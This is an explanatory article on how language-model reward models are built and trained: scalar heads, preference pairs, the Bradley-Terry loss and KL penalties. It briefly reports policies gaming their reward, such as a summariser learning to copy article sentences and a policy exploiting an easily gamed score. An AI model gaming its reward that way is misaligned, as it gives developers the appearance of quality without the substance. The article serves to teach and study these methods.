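# Language models as reward models and judges: scoring helpfulness with a scalar head

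## What is a reward model, and what is it for?

A reward model is a language model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score instead of text. A higher score represents a better answer. Developers use these scores mostly to train chatbots and other assistants, because much of what people want from an assistant has no exact test.

A program can check some answers, for example by running code or comparing a sum with the known result. A developer whose training questions are all of this kind doesn't need a reward model. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes such a case. Every prompt in the reinforcement-learning data came with a programmatic check, so the team never trained a reward model and avoided adding a reward model's noise to the training signal.

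It is hard to write down a rule for judging helpfulness. Suppose a user asks why the leaves of a basil plant are turning yellow. Answer A is that the soil is probably too wet, and that the user should push a finger into it and, if it is damp an inch down, wait a few days before watering. Answer B is that yellow leaves can have many causes, including water, light, nutrients, pests and disease, and that plants need the right care. Most people would pick A, even though B is no less accurate and mentions more of the relevant topics. A formula that counted words in common with an expert's answer might well put B first.

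Researchers who build summarisation systems long relied on ROUGE, a formula that measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) compared ROUGE with a reward model. The reward model was better at predicting which summary people would prefer, and people judged summaries optimised against it to be better than those optimised against ROUGE.

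People can choose between answers more reliably than they can score them. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set out to handle tasks where a person can recognise good behaviour but not demonstrate it, and found that in some domains people could compare behaviours more easily than give them numerical scores. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found a similar problem with text, where people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently when asked for an absolute number. The usual training data is therefore the preference pair, which consists of two answers to one prompt, labelled to show which one a person chose and which they rejected. The basil question with A chosen and B rejected is one such pair.

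### From a pair of answers to a score

A reward model starts as an ordinary pretrained language model, called the backbone. The backbone reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and for each token computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers that represents the text up to that point. A normal language model uses the latest hidden state to predict the next token. A scalar reward model instead has a small added layer, the scalar head, that turns the final hidden state into a single number, the score. Training on many preference pairs then pushes the scores of chosen answers above those of rejected ones.

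Suppose the finished model gives A a score of 2.1 and B a score of 0.4. Under the standard assumption about how scores relate to choices, the gap of 1.7 predicts that a person would prefer A about 85 per cent of the time. The prediction depends only on the gap, so adding ten to both scores would not change it, and a score of 2.1 does not by itself mean that A is good.

Researchers use a reward model instead of asking people to score every output mainly because reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and shifts towards whatever earns more reward, needs far more scores than people can supply. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiments on writing style, the language model went through two million training episodes, each producing a piece of text that needed a score. People supplied 5,000 judgements, or one for every 400 scores.

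### What developers do with the score

The best-known use of a reward model is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) laid out the version that most later work follows. Contractors first wrote model answers to prompts, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, to imitate them. Contractors then ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model on the comparisons in those rankings. In the last step, the fine-tuned model answered about 31,000 further prompts that had no human labels. The reward model scored the answers, and the training algorithm made high-scoring ones more likely. The model that writes the answers is called the policy.

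A policy under this kind of pressure can drift a long way from where it began. The reward model learned from a certain range of text, and its scores deserve less trust outside that range. The usual precaution is to charge the policy for moving. Where $r(x,y)$ is the score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the policy actually receives

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

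Here $\pi$ is the probability that the current policy gives to the answer, $\rho$ is the probability that the starting model gave it, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. If training has made answer A four times as likely, the logarithm is about 1.39, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 the penalty lowers the answer's score from 2.1 to 1.96. The average of that logarithm over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence, the standard measure of how far the policy has moved from the starting model. It is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities. Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty also discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer.

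Best-of-n selection uses the same score without retraining the policy. A developer draws, say, sixteen answers to the basil question, scores them all and shows the user the highest-scoring one. But every question then takes sixteen answers' worth of computation.

The score can also filter training data, a use that Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) mention alongside RLHF in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. A developer with many answers of mixed quality scores them, discards the weak ones and trains on the rest. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) points out that the reward model's training only compares answers to the same prompt, so scores under different prompts need not share a scale. Keeping the best few answers to each prompt is therefore safer than applying a single cut-off to all the answers.

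A trained reward model also has smaller uses. Ouyang and colleagues used theirs to choose between versions of their fine-tuned model. They also used it to pick the winner of a contest in which two of the authors each spent an hour looking for the best text to put before GPT-3's prompts.

### Related kinds of model

A scalar reward model gives a score without reasons. The main alternative is the generative judge, a language model that keeps its ability to write and writes out its verdict. A developer can prompt an existing model with the basil question, both answers and an instruction to explain which is better and then name the winner, or can train a model for the job. The judge in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a report on a model from the chip company NVIDIA, first reasons through the strengths and weaknesses of two answers, then gives each one a helpfulness score and ranks them. Writing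 out this reasoning takes more computation than producing a single number, and may not make the verdict more reliable. Terminology varies, and many authors call such judges "generative reward models" and the scalar kind "discriminative".

Two other related models have confusingly similar names. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* distinguishes them by what they predict. An outcome reward model, trained on answers labelled right or wrong, estimates the probability that an answer is correct. A process reward model scores each step in a chain of reasoning.

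### How the method reached assistants

The method was used in games and simulated robotics before it was applied to language. Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which was better. They fitted a neural network reward function to these choices while training the agent to maximise the resulting reward. People gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of what the agent did. About an hour of their time was enough to teach new behaviours such as a backflip, for which it is unclear how to write a reward by hand.

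Ziegler and colleagues then put the reward function on top of a pretrained language model, a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. When the task was to continue a passage in a given style, people preferred the trained model's text to the original model's 86 per cent of the time. The method worked less well for summarisation, where the policy trained with 60,000 judgements copied whole sentences from the article. The researchers had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and some labellers apparently treated copied text as a quick sign of accuracy. The reward model therefore learned preferences that differed somewhat from what the researchers wanted.

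Stiennon and colleagues responded by working much more closely with their labellers, and collected about 65,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Their 1.3-billion-parameter policy beat the human-written reference summaries in 61 per cent of comparisons. A model ten times its size, trained only to imitate such summaries, beat them in 43 per cent. Part of the policy's advantage came from writing longer summaries, but correcting for length lowered its win rate by only about five percentage points.

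Researchers then moved from summaries to general assistants. Askell and colleagues, at Anthropic, proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless, and built an interface that showed people two replies and typically asked them to choose the more helpful and honest one. They also found that learning from preferences beat imitation on tasks where quality is a matter of degree, such as summarising, but did about as well as imitation on pass-or-fail tasks, such as writing code that runs correctly. Ouyang and colleagues applied RLHF to prompts that customers had sent to OpenAI. Labellers preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model, one of the InstructGPT family, to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters. The preferences behind that result were mostly those of about 40 contractors and the researchers who instructed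 them, and Ouyang and colleagues state explicitly that these preferences do not represent human values in general.

### Scalar reward models in recent systems

Several developers have since moved to generative judges. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) names one as the main source of reward, and NVIDIA made the change between two versions of the same model line. The earlier version, described in *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, December 2025), is still one of the best-documented recent uses of a scalar reward model. NVIDIA's team built the reward model on a 72-billion-parameter backbone, trained it on 82,000 preference pairs, and used it to score policies with only 8 and 14 billion parameters. InstructGPT, by contrast, used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to score policies of up to 175 billion parameters. NVIDIA's team wanted the larger scorer because it was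 more reliable on unfamiliar answers. They also dropped the KL penalty altogether.

Wang and colleagues removed mathematics and competitive-programming prompts from this stage because programs can check those answers more reliably. In an early run that included the mathematics prompts, results on a competition-mathematics test fell by 2 per cent. After this stage, one of the 8-billion-parameter models rose from 70.0 to 90.1 on Arena-Hard, a set of open-ended questions judged by another language model, but fell from 70.8 to 50.1 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions such as a word limit. They attributed the fall mainly to overlap between the training and test prompts, and partly to the reward model favouring qualities that can conflict with strict constraints. Later training stages, whose rewards included rule-based checks, raised the IFEval score to 90.2.

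Nine months later, in *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at Amazon trained a 106-billion-parameter model in eight stages, the last of which was RLHF with an existing public 8-billion-parameter scalar reward model. They put RLHF last so that the policy would have less time to exploit a score they considered easy to game, whereas NVIDIA had put it first because it made answers less verbose, which helped the later reasoning stages. The Amazon team decided against direct preference optimisation, which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, because they wanted to score the policy's own answers.

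A raw reward score also means little by itself. When Chang and colleagues ran the reward model over existing preference data, the rejected answers in one dataset averaged 12.08, while the chosen answers in another averaged −4.23. Training on the most varied set of prompts they tried raised the reward slowly but worsened scientific reasoning and instruction-following, and they settled on a simpler set of about 76,000 prompts. With that set, the win rate rose from 83.1 to 89.1 per cent on the hard prompts of a newer Arena-Hard and from 38.6 to 53.0 per cent on creative writing, again with a language model as judge. The creative-writing rate is still below the 60.3 per cent of GLM-4.5-Air, the original developer's release from the same base model, and Chang and colleagues note that they have not tried a reward model tuned for style.

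## How is a language model made to output a score?

The scalar head replaces the language model's last layer, which gives a number to every token in the vocabulary. The rest of the model starts out unchanged.

### From text to hidden states

The developer's code first wraps the basil question and answer A in the backbone's chat template, a fixed pattern of markers that shows where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. A mismatch at this step can ruin the model. When Wang and colleagues were choosing a backbone for NVIDIA's reward model, they tried Qwen3-14B, which has a mode for reasoning before it answers and a mode for answering directly. After training on preference pairs, it scored 91.7 per cent in the direct mode on RewardBench, a standard test made of preference pairs. In the reasoning mode it scored 46.4 per cent, worse than guessing. They suspected that their preference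 data was poorly suited to the reasoning mode.

The developer also decides which text to score. When a policy reasons before answering, Wang and colleagues cut out the reasoning and score only the final answer. If the policy reaches its length limit before it finishes reasoning, they score the whole unfinished text. Such texts usually get low scores because the reward model's training data contained none like them.

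The tokenizer then splits the text into tokens, and each token enters the backbone as a vector. Each layer updates every token's vector by adding a result computed partly from other tokens' vectors. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes two open models, the smaller of which has about 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, applied the trained head of a version of this model to the vectors after each layer to see where the preference appears. On helpfulness pairs, the score gap between the better and the worse answer reached half its final size only about 90 per cent of the way through the layers. This does not establish that the late layers produce the judgement. In a second experiment, Nadaf swapped the output of single components between the two answers, and the first measurement did not predict the resulting changes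 in score (the rank correlation was −0.26).

### Why the score comes from the last token

The last layer produces a hidden state for every token, but the head uses only one. Almost all chat models process text from left to right, so a token's hidden state can draw only on that token and the ones before it. For example, the hidden state at the word "wet" in answer A contains nothing about the later advice to push a finger into the soil. Only the last token's hidden state can draw on the whole text.

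Instead of using the last token's hidden state, a reward model can average the hidden states over the answer. In *You Only Judge Once*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods in a reward model for text, images and video. Its mean result over six benchmarks was 64.8 with the last token and 64.6 with averaging, so the choice made almost no difference there.

Reading the score from the wrong token is a more serious mistake. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt OpenAI's summarisation experiments and printed the head's output at every position of one summary. The summary ends with "leave me alone?" and an end-of-text token. The head outputs −4.63 at "leave", −3.93 at "me", −1.83 at "alone", 0.24 at the question mark and 0.65 at the end-of-text token. Only 0.65 is a score, because training did not use the head's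 output at the other positions. In all the examples that Huang and colleagues looked at, the outputs at those other positions were almost always negative.

Padding makes this mistake easy. Texts processed together on a graphics processor must be the same length, so the software fills out the shorter ones with a padding token. Code that takes the score at the last position will often score the padding. Huang and colleagues' code finds the first padding token and steps back one place. But many developers also use the end-of-text token as padding. The search then stops at the real end-of-text token and steps back to the question mark, which gives 0.24 in the example. Another reason Huang and colleagues warn against this practice is that training code ignores padding, so a policy trained this way never learns to end its answers.

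An answer with no end-of-text token has no defined score. Huang and colleagues give it a fixed score of −1, which also pushes the policy to finish within the length limit. Padding the text on the left instead of the right hardly changes the score, provided the code tells the model which positions to ignore. For their largest reward model, the switch changed the average score by about 0.0005.

### The arithmetic of the head

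The head multiplies each number in the hidden state $h$ by its own weight, adds up the results and then adds a constant:

$$r = w \cdot h + b$$

Suppose that hidden states had three numbers instead of thousands, and that training had arrived at the weights $w = (1.0, -0.5, 2.0)$ and the constant $b = 0.1$. If the hidden state at the end of answer A is $(0.8, 0.4, 0.7)$ and the one at the end of answer B is $(0.9, 0.8, -0.1)$, then

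$$r_A = 0.8 - 0.2 + 1.4 + 0.1 = 2.1$$

$$r_B = 0.9 - 0.4 - 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.4$$

Nearly all of the 1.7 gap comes from the third number. The constant cancels out of the gap, so developers can use it to choose a zero point. Huang and colleagues set the constant after training so that the human-written summaries scored 0 on average, and OpenAI did the same for InstructGPT with example answers written by its contractors.

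The score has no upper or lower limit, so no fixed score is sure to be low enough to penalize a bad answer. When Wang and colleagues wanted to penalize answers that switched to another language, they gave them the lowest score in the batch minus 10.

If the hidden state has 4,096 numbers, the head has 4,096 weights and one constant. On a backbone of 8 billion parameters, that is about one parameter in two million. The head replaces a far bigger layer, which has a row of weights for every token in the vocabulary. In *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025), replacing that layer shrank a very small model from 70 million parameters to 44 million.

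A more elaborate head seems to help little. In *You Only Judge Once*, a linear head averaged 64.0 on the six benchmarks, while two-layer heads averaged between 60.5 and 64.8, depending on the function between the layers.

### What training changes

A developer could train only the head, but some sets of preferences can't be fit without changing the backbone too. In the toy example, subtracting B's hidden state from A's gives $(-0.1, -0.4, 0.8)$, and the head scores A above B only if its weights turn this difference into a positive number. Suppose that in a second preference pair, subtracting the rejected answer's hidden state from the chosen answer's gives $(0.1, 0.4, -0.8)$. This is the negative of the first difference, so any weights that put A above B will get the second pair wrong. To get both right, training has to change the backbone so that it produces different hidden states.

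Developers therefore usually train the backbone along with the head. *CRISP* (2026) is a typical recent example. It builds reward models for cultural propriety from two small Qwen3 models, applying a randomly initialized linear head to the last non-padding token and training every parameter.

In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) measured how much freezing the backbone reduces a reward model's performance. They tested a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters on held-out pairs from the training source.

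| Training pairs | Frozen backbone | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 63.9% | 68.8% |
| 400,000 | 63.8% | 72.1% |

Ten times as much data did not improve the frozen model, although its head was more flexible than a linear one. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) reports that a linear head on fixed hidden states performed similarly, picking the preferred reply in 60.8 per cent of pairs.

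Freezing the model is still useful when computing power or data is scarce, and as a baseline before full fine-tuning (*Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, 2025). It can also work well on a narrower task. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) got strong results by training only a linear head on frozen vision-language models, using image captions and altered versions of them. Perhaps the hidden states of such a model already separate right captions from wrong ones, but separate helpful responses from unhelpful ones less clearly.

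Low-rank adapters (LoRA) are a compromise between training the head alone and fine-tuning the whole model. They leave each large weight matrix unchanged and add a correction, the product of two thin matrices. Training changes only the thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a correction of rank 16 has about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. *Less is Enough* (2026) found that adapters gave consistently better reward models than training the head alone. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) found that adapters did slightly worse than full fine-tuning on the smallest backbones and matched it on the largest. The rank made little difference on a visual question-answering task, where reward models with ranks from 1 to 32 were all between 0.6 and 1.2 points less accurate than the fully tuned one.

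Full fine-tuning can damage features that the backbone learned in pretraining, because the head starts with random weights and the first corrections it passes down are partly arbitrary. To limit this damage, Yang and colleagues kept the old word-predicting layer next to the new head and continued training it to reproduce the chosen answers. With 400,000 pairs, accuracy rose only from 72.1 to 73.2 per cent on familiar data, but from 73.4 to 79.8 per cent on HHH-Alignment, a test set unlike the training data. The larger gain suggests that ordinary training had done real damage.

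### The starting point

Reward models start from different versions of a language model. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used a version of GPT-3 that it had already fine-tuned on public language tasks such as question answering. It did so mostly for historical reasons, and starting from plain GPT-3 or from the model trained on contractors' answers worked about as well. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta started from checkpoints of the chat model so that the scorer would have the same knowledge as the model it was scoring. A scorer without some of that knowledge could not tell whether some of the chat model's statements were true.

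Later teams have mostly started from a finished chat model. Liu and colleagues used the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 27B, and Wang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Wang's team also tried WorldPM, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that had been further trained on about 15 million preference examples. WorldPM was ahead early in training, but the ordinary chat model caught up and finished at 95.2 per cent on RewardBench, compared with 94.1 for WorldPM. The score also reflects values already present in the starting model.

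The head has no earlier weights to start from, so Huang and colleagues draw them at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d+1}$, where $d$ is the length of the hidden state. For a length of 4,096, the standard deviation is about 1/64. If the numbers in the hidden state are around 1 in size, the first scores are also around 1, however wide the model is. Huang and colleagues noticed that the paper by Stiennon and colleagues leaves out the square root, but its released code includes it. Without the square root, the weights would be 64 times smaller at this width.

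*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives nearly the same formula and mentions setting all the head's weights to zero as another common practice. With zero weights, every answer starts with the same score. The first training step then changes only the head, because the gradient that reaches the backbone is proportional to the head's weights.

### Heads with several outputs

Some reward models output several numbers, one for each quality the developer wants to track. Each number is computed from the same hidden state, with its own weights and constant. This suits a dataset such as NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, in which people rated every answer on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. NVIDIA's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which was trained on that dataset, has such a head.

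Best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning still need a single number, so the developer has to combine the outputs. The simplest way is a weighted sum:

$$r = \sum_k g_k \,(w_k \cdot h + b_k)$$

If the weights $g_k$ are the same for every prompt, this formula gives the same score as a single-output head whose weights are the sum of $g_k w_k$. A model in *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models* (2025) averages five scalar heads, which is also equivalent to scoring with one head. The separate outputs may still affect what the backbone learns, and they let a developer inspect the parts or change their balance later.

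ArmoRM, an open 8-billion-parameter reward model, avoids this by letting the weights depend on the prompt. It has 19 outputs, and a small extra network uses the prompt to set how much each one counts. Verbosity could then count heavily against an answer when the user has asked for one sentence, and hardly at all when the user wants an essay. Because the weights vary, no single set of head weights describes the model, so Nadaf had to use the average of the 19 as an approximation.

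ArmoRM's combined scores are also much closer together, so small errors matter more. On helpfulness pairs, Nadaf found an average gap of 0.08 between the two answers, compared with 6.4 for the Skywork model. The two models are about equally accurate. When Liu and colleagues used ArmoRM to select training data, it often rated answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama above those from 70-billion-parameter ones. They attributed this to bias in ArmoRM and manually subtracted 0.1 from the smaller model's scores.

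A model can also add up grades for separate qualities instead of taking a weighted sum of raw outputs. *IntelliAsk* (2026), which trains models to ask good questions about research papers, puts a small transformer head for each quality on a frozen 20-billion-parameter backbone. Each head selects a grade, and the score is their sum. Any such sum lets one quality make up for another, so a clear and complete answer with a factual error can still score higher than a plainer, correct one.

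### What a score costs

A scalar reward model scores each answer in one forward pass, meaning one run through all its layers. It can process all the answer's tokens together because the answer already exists. A generative judge needs a new pass for every token it writes, so a 300-token verdict takes about 300 passes, one after another. A scalar model scores sixteen answers in sixteen passes, while a judge that compared every pair of them would have to write 120 verdicts. But the scalar model can't work through a calculation in writing before it outputs a score.

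Yang and colleagues reduced the computation further in *You Only Judge Once* by placing all the candidate answers in a single text and reading a score at the end of each. With four answers about a video, this was up to 3.9 times faster because the model had to process the video only once. For images, it was about twice as fast. Accuracy rose from 54.0 to 64.8 on one backbone and from 63.0 to 65.1 on another, though on the second backbone separate scoring did slightly better on tests with only two answers. The drawback is that an answer's score now depends on the answers placed before it. The last answer's hidden state can draw on all the others and the first answer's on none, so Yang and colleagues shuffled the order during training to keep the model from favouring a position.

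## How do comparisons teach it to score?

A preference pair has no target score for either answer, so training needs an assumption that links scores to choices. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to rank things from paired comparisons. Chess ratings use an equivalent formula.

### From choices to a loss

The model gives every item a positive strength $p$. The chance that one item beats another is its share of their combined strength:

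$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}$$

An item with twice its rival's strength wins two times in three. A reward model's scores can be negative, so the strength has to be the exponential of the score, $p = e^{r}$. Writing $r_c$ and $r_r$ for the scores of the chosen and rejected answers, and dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_c}$, Lambert gets

$$P(\text{chosen preferred}) = \frac{e^{r_c}}{e^{r_c} + e^{r_r}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_c - r_r)}} = \sigma(r_c - r_r)$$

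Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and turns zero into one half.

Training looks for the parameters that make people's actual choices as probable as possible. The probability of many separate choices is a product, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. With a minus sign in front, each pair contributes a loss for training to reduce:

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$$

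Suppose partway through training the model scores basil answer A at 1.2 and answer B at 0.4. The gap of 0.8 corresponds to a probability of 0.69 that a person prefers A. If the person did prefer A, the loss is 0.37. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss would be 1.17.

The slope of the loss determines how strongly a pair raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected one's. Both changes have the same weight, $1 - \sigma(r_c - r_r)$, which is 0.69 when the chosen answer is behind by 0.8, 0.31 when it is ahead by 0.8, and 0.007 when it is ahead by 5. Most of the training signal therefore comes from pairs that the model gets wrong or only just gets right. The drawback is that a mislabelled pair has the most influence when the model is confidently correct.

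In the toy head from the previous section, the gap between A and B was 1.7, which gives this push a weight of 0.154. A training step moves the head's weights in the direction of A's hidden state minus B's, which was $(-0.1, -0.4, 0.8)$. With a step size of 1, the weights change by $(-0.015, -0.062, 0.124)$, and the gap grows from 1.7 to about 1.83. The head's constant doesn't change, because the push up from the chosen answer cancels the push down from the rejected one.

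### Learning from answers that appear only once

In sport, every team plays many matches, but in a typical preference dataset each answer appears in only one comparison. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts such datasets with a public contest between chatbots, in which 130 models met in more than 1.7 million comparisons, or over 26,000 for each model. Estimating a separate score for each of $N$ answers takes on the order of $N \log N$ comparisons, but a dataset of pairs has only $N/2$.

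A reward model can learn from so few comparisons because it computes every score from text with the same parameters, rather than estimating each score separately. Training on the basil pair therefore also changes the scores of answers about tomatoes or tax returns. Sun and colleagues proved that, for a small network that takes fixed embeddings as input, the estimated rewards approach the true ones as comparisons accumulate, apart from an unknown constant. The proof requires the true rewards to vary smoothly with the embeddings. Estimation works best when the compared answers are fairly close in quality, because if one answer nearly always wins, the choices give little information about how much better it is.

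A developer who uses this loss assumes that every answer has a fixed true value, and that each rater perceives that value with some personal error and picks the answer that seems better. The loss also assumes that the difference between a rater's two errors follows a logistic distribution. If it followed a normal distribution instead, the result would be the older Thurstone model, which has a similar S-shaped curve.

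### What the comparisons leave open

Only the gap between two answers to the same prompt enters the loss. A developer could therefore add any amount $c(x)$ that depends on the prompt alone:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$$

Adding the same offset to the scores of both answers to a prompt leaves every gap, probability and loss unchanged. Suppose the basil answers score 2.1 and 0.4, and two limericks written for another prompt score −3.0 and −5.2. Limerick scores of 7.0 and 4.8 would fit the preference data equally well. Nobody compared a limerick with advice about basil, so the data don't determine which of the two winning answers is better. The trained network still produces definite scores, but no rater judged the offsets in them, which come from the network's starting weights and the parameters that prompts share.

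A score of zero has no meaning. The final Bradley-Terry model in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) scored the answers in RewardBench from −33.50 to 2.654.

Comparing answers to different prompts would remove most of this freedom. Sun and colleagues found that such comparisons produced better reward models than same-prompt comparisons, especially when the two answers to a prompt were nearly equal in quality. But existing reward models labelled the comparisons in these experiments, and a reward model can compare any two answers by their scores. People may not be able to say whether a good limerick is better than good plant advice, and different people might mean different things by "better".

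### Why the scale still matters

Multiplying the scores changes the loss, unlike adding the same constant to all of them. If the scores for A and B double from 1.2 and 0.4 to 2.4 and 0.8, the predicted probability that people prefer A rises from 0.69 to 0.83. If people actually prefer A 69 per cent of the time, enough repeated judgements of the same pair would show that 0.83 is too high.

Most datasets have a single label per pair, so a model that already ranks every training pair correctly can always lower its loss by multiplying all its scores by a number above one. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove in *Beyond Binary Preferences* that two related losses likewise have no finite best solution in that case unless the developer penalizes large values. The scale of a reward model's scores therefore depends partly on how long its developer trained it.

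This makes no difference to best-of-n selection, which uses only the order. It matters for a policy trained under a KL penalty, because the policy receives the score minus $\beta$ times its log-probability change. Doubling every score has the same effect on the best policy as halving $\beta$. That best policy is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\rho$ is again the starting model. With $\beta$ at 1, a gap of 0.8 multiplies the odds of answer A against answer B by 2.2, and a gap of 1.6 multiplies them by 5.0. Two reward models that agree about every ranking can thus produce quite different policies at the same setting of $\beta$. The prompt offset $c(x)$ drops out of this formula, because it multiplies the weight of every answer to the prompt by the same factor.

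Meta's team whitened the scores in *Llama 2* before reinforcement learning, partly to keep them in balance with the KL penalty. Whitening shifts and rescales scores to a standard average and spread. The team set the penalty's weight, $\beta$, to 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones. The effect of a given $\beta$ depends on the spread of the scores.

OpenAI added the same constant to all of InstructGPT's reward scores so that contractors' example answers averaged 0. In theory, such a shift doesn't change which policy is best, but it can matter in practice when other parts of the reward are fixed numbers. For example, Huang and colleagues give unfinished answers a score of −1, which is a penalty if ordinary answers average 0 but would be a large reward if they averaged −15. Using one shift for all prompts doesn't make scores comparable across prompts.

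### One pass through the data

Developers commonly train a reward model for one epoch, using each pair once. Meta's team found that longer training could lead to overfitting, where the model fits its training pairs better but does worse on new ones. They used batches of 512 pairs and, for the largest model, a maximum learning rate of 0.000005.

The rule has exceptions. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of answer length in RLHF, reward models usually trained for one or two epochs, and accuracy on held-out pairs had not fallen significantly even after five. But accuracy measures only how often the preferred answer scores higher, so it can hold steady while the gaps between scores widen and the implied probabilities become overconfident.

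Rankings make overfitting more likely. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so the longest rankings for InstructGPT, with nine answers, contained 36. Ouyang and colleagues first shuffled all the pairs into one dataset. Each answer could then appear in up to eight separate updates, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They solved this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together and averaging their losses:

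$$L = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{\text{pairs}} \log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$$

The model now scores each answer once and reuses that score in every comparison, so 36 pairs need only nine forward passes. Accuracy on held-out comparisons improved considerably. Lambert notes that averaging the loss over each prompt's pairs also stops a prompt with nine answers from counting more than a prompt with four.

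*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a different source of rankings. For some prompts, annotators improved the chosen answer by editing it, which gave Meta three answers ranked from best to worst: edited, chosen, rejected. During training, Meta put each prompt and all its answers in one text, with the answers in random order, and found that this saved computation without reducing accuracy.

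### Using the strength of a preference

A rater who finds A far better than B produces the same pair as a rater who finds A slightly better. Many datasets also record how strong the preference is, but the plain loss doesn't use that information.

For Llama 2, raters marked the chosen answer as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (with "unsure" in the same category). Meta's team then subtracted a margin $m$ from the gap, with a larger margin for a stronger preference:

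$$L = -\log \sigma(r_c - r_r - m)$$

Meta tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0, among other sets. The basil pair's gap of 0.8 is well below a margin of 3, so the loss rises from 0.37 to 2.3 and the weight from 0.31 to 0.90, and training keeps pushing the scores of A and B apart. The margin made the helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially on pairs whose answers differed clearly. Meta removed it for Llama 3 because the improvement shrank as the dataset grew. Perhaps a larger dataset already shows the model which differences matter most.

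Wang and colleagues put the strength outside the logarithm instead. Their scaled loss is

$$L = -m \log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$$

with $m$ equal to 1, 2 or 3. This is like showing the model a strong preference three times and a slight one once. At a gap of 0.8 the two methods push a strong preference about equally hard, with weights of 0.93 for the scaled loss and 0.90 for the margin. At a gap of 3 the scaled loss has almost stopped pushing, at 0.14, while the margin loss is still at 0.50. The margin therefore tends to produce larger scores, which a developer has to allow for when setting $\beta$.

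Both methods depend on hand-chosen numbers, and people may not use words like "slightly" in the same way. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) propose a simpler question, which is in which of two preference pairs the better answer is further ahead. The current score gap in the weaker pair becomes the margin for the stronger pair. They hold that margin fixed during each update because training could otherwise reduce the loss by scoring the weaker pair's answers in the wrong order.

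A test of the idea used direct preference optimisation with labels derived from AI ratings. One way of sampling the questions raised accuracy on held-out pairs about eight percentage points above the nearest alternative, but the gain came from weak preferences, and it got fewer of the strong ones right. Another way of sampling was less accurate but tracked the sizes of the differences better and worked better for writing answers. So a reward model's overall accuracy can rise while it gets worse at the distinctions people care about most.

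### Regression on ratings

A developer can also ask people to rate each answer separately and train the model to predict the rating. If raters give answer A a helpfulness of 4 out of 4 and answer B a 2, the loss is the squared error:

$$L = (r_A - 4)^2 + (r_B - 2)^2$$

This fixes the zero point and the scale. A score near 4 means a perfectly helpful answer, whatever the prompt, so a developer can filter data with a single cut-off. But ratings lose some precision. In the HelpSteer2 data, people still consistently preferred one answer in 45.5 per cent of the pairs whose two answers had the same helpfulness rating.

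No public dataset had both kinds of label for the same answers, so it was hard to tell which approach trained better reward models. Wang and colleagues collected both. Three to five annotators rated both answers to a prompt, then chose the one they preferred and marked the preference as one of three strengths. After filtering, 7,118 preference pairs remained. All the models started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and the table gives their overall percentages on RewardBench.

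| Loss | Starting from the chat model | Starting from the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0 | – |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5 | 92.7 |
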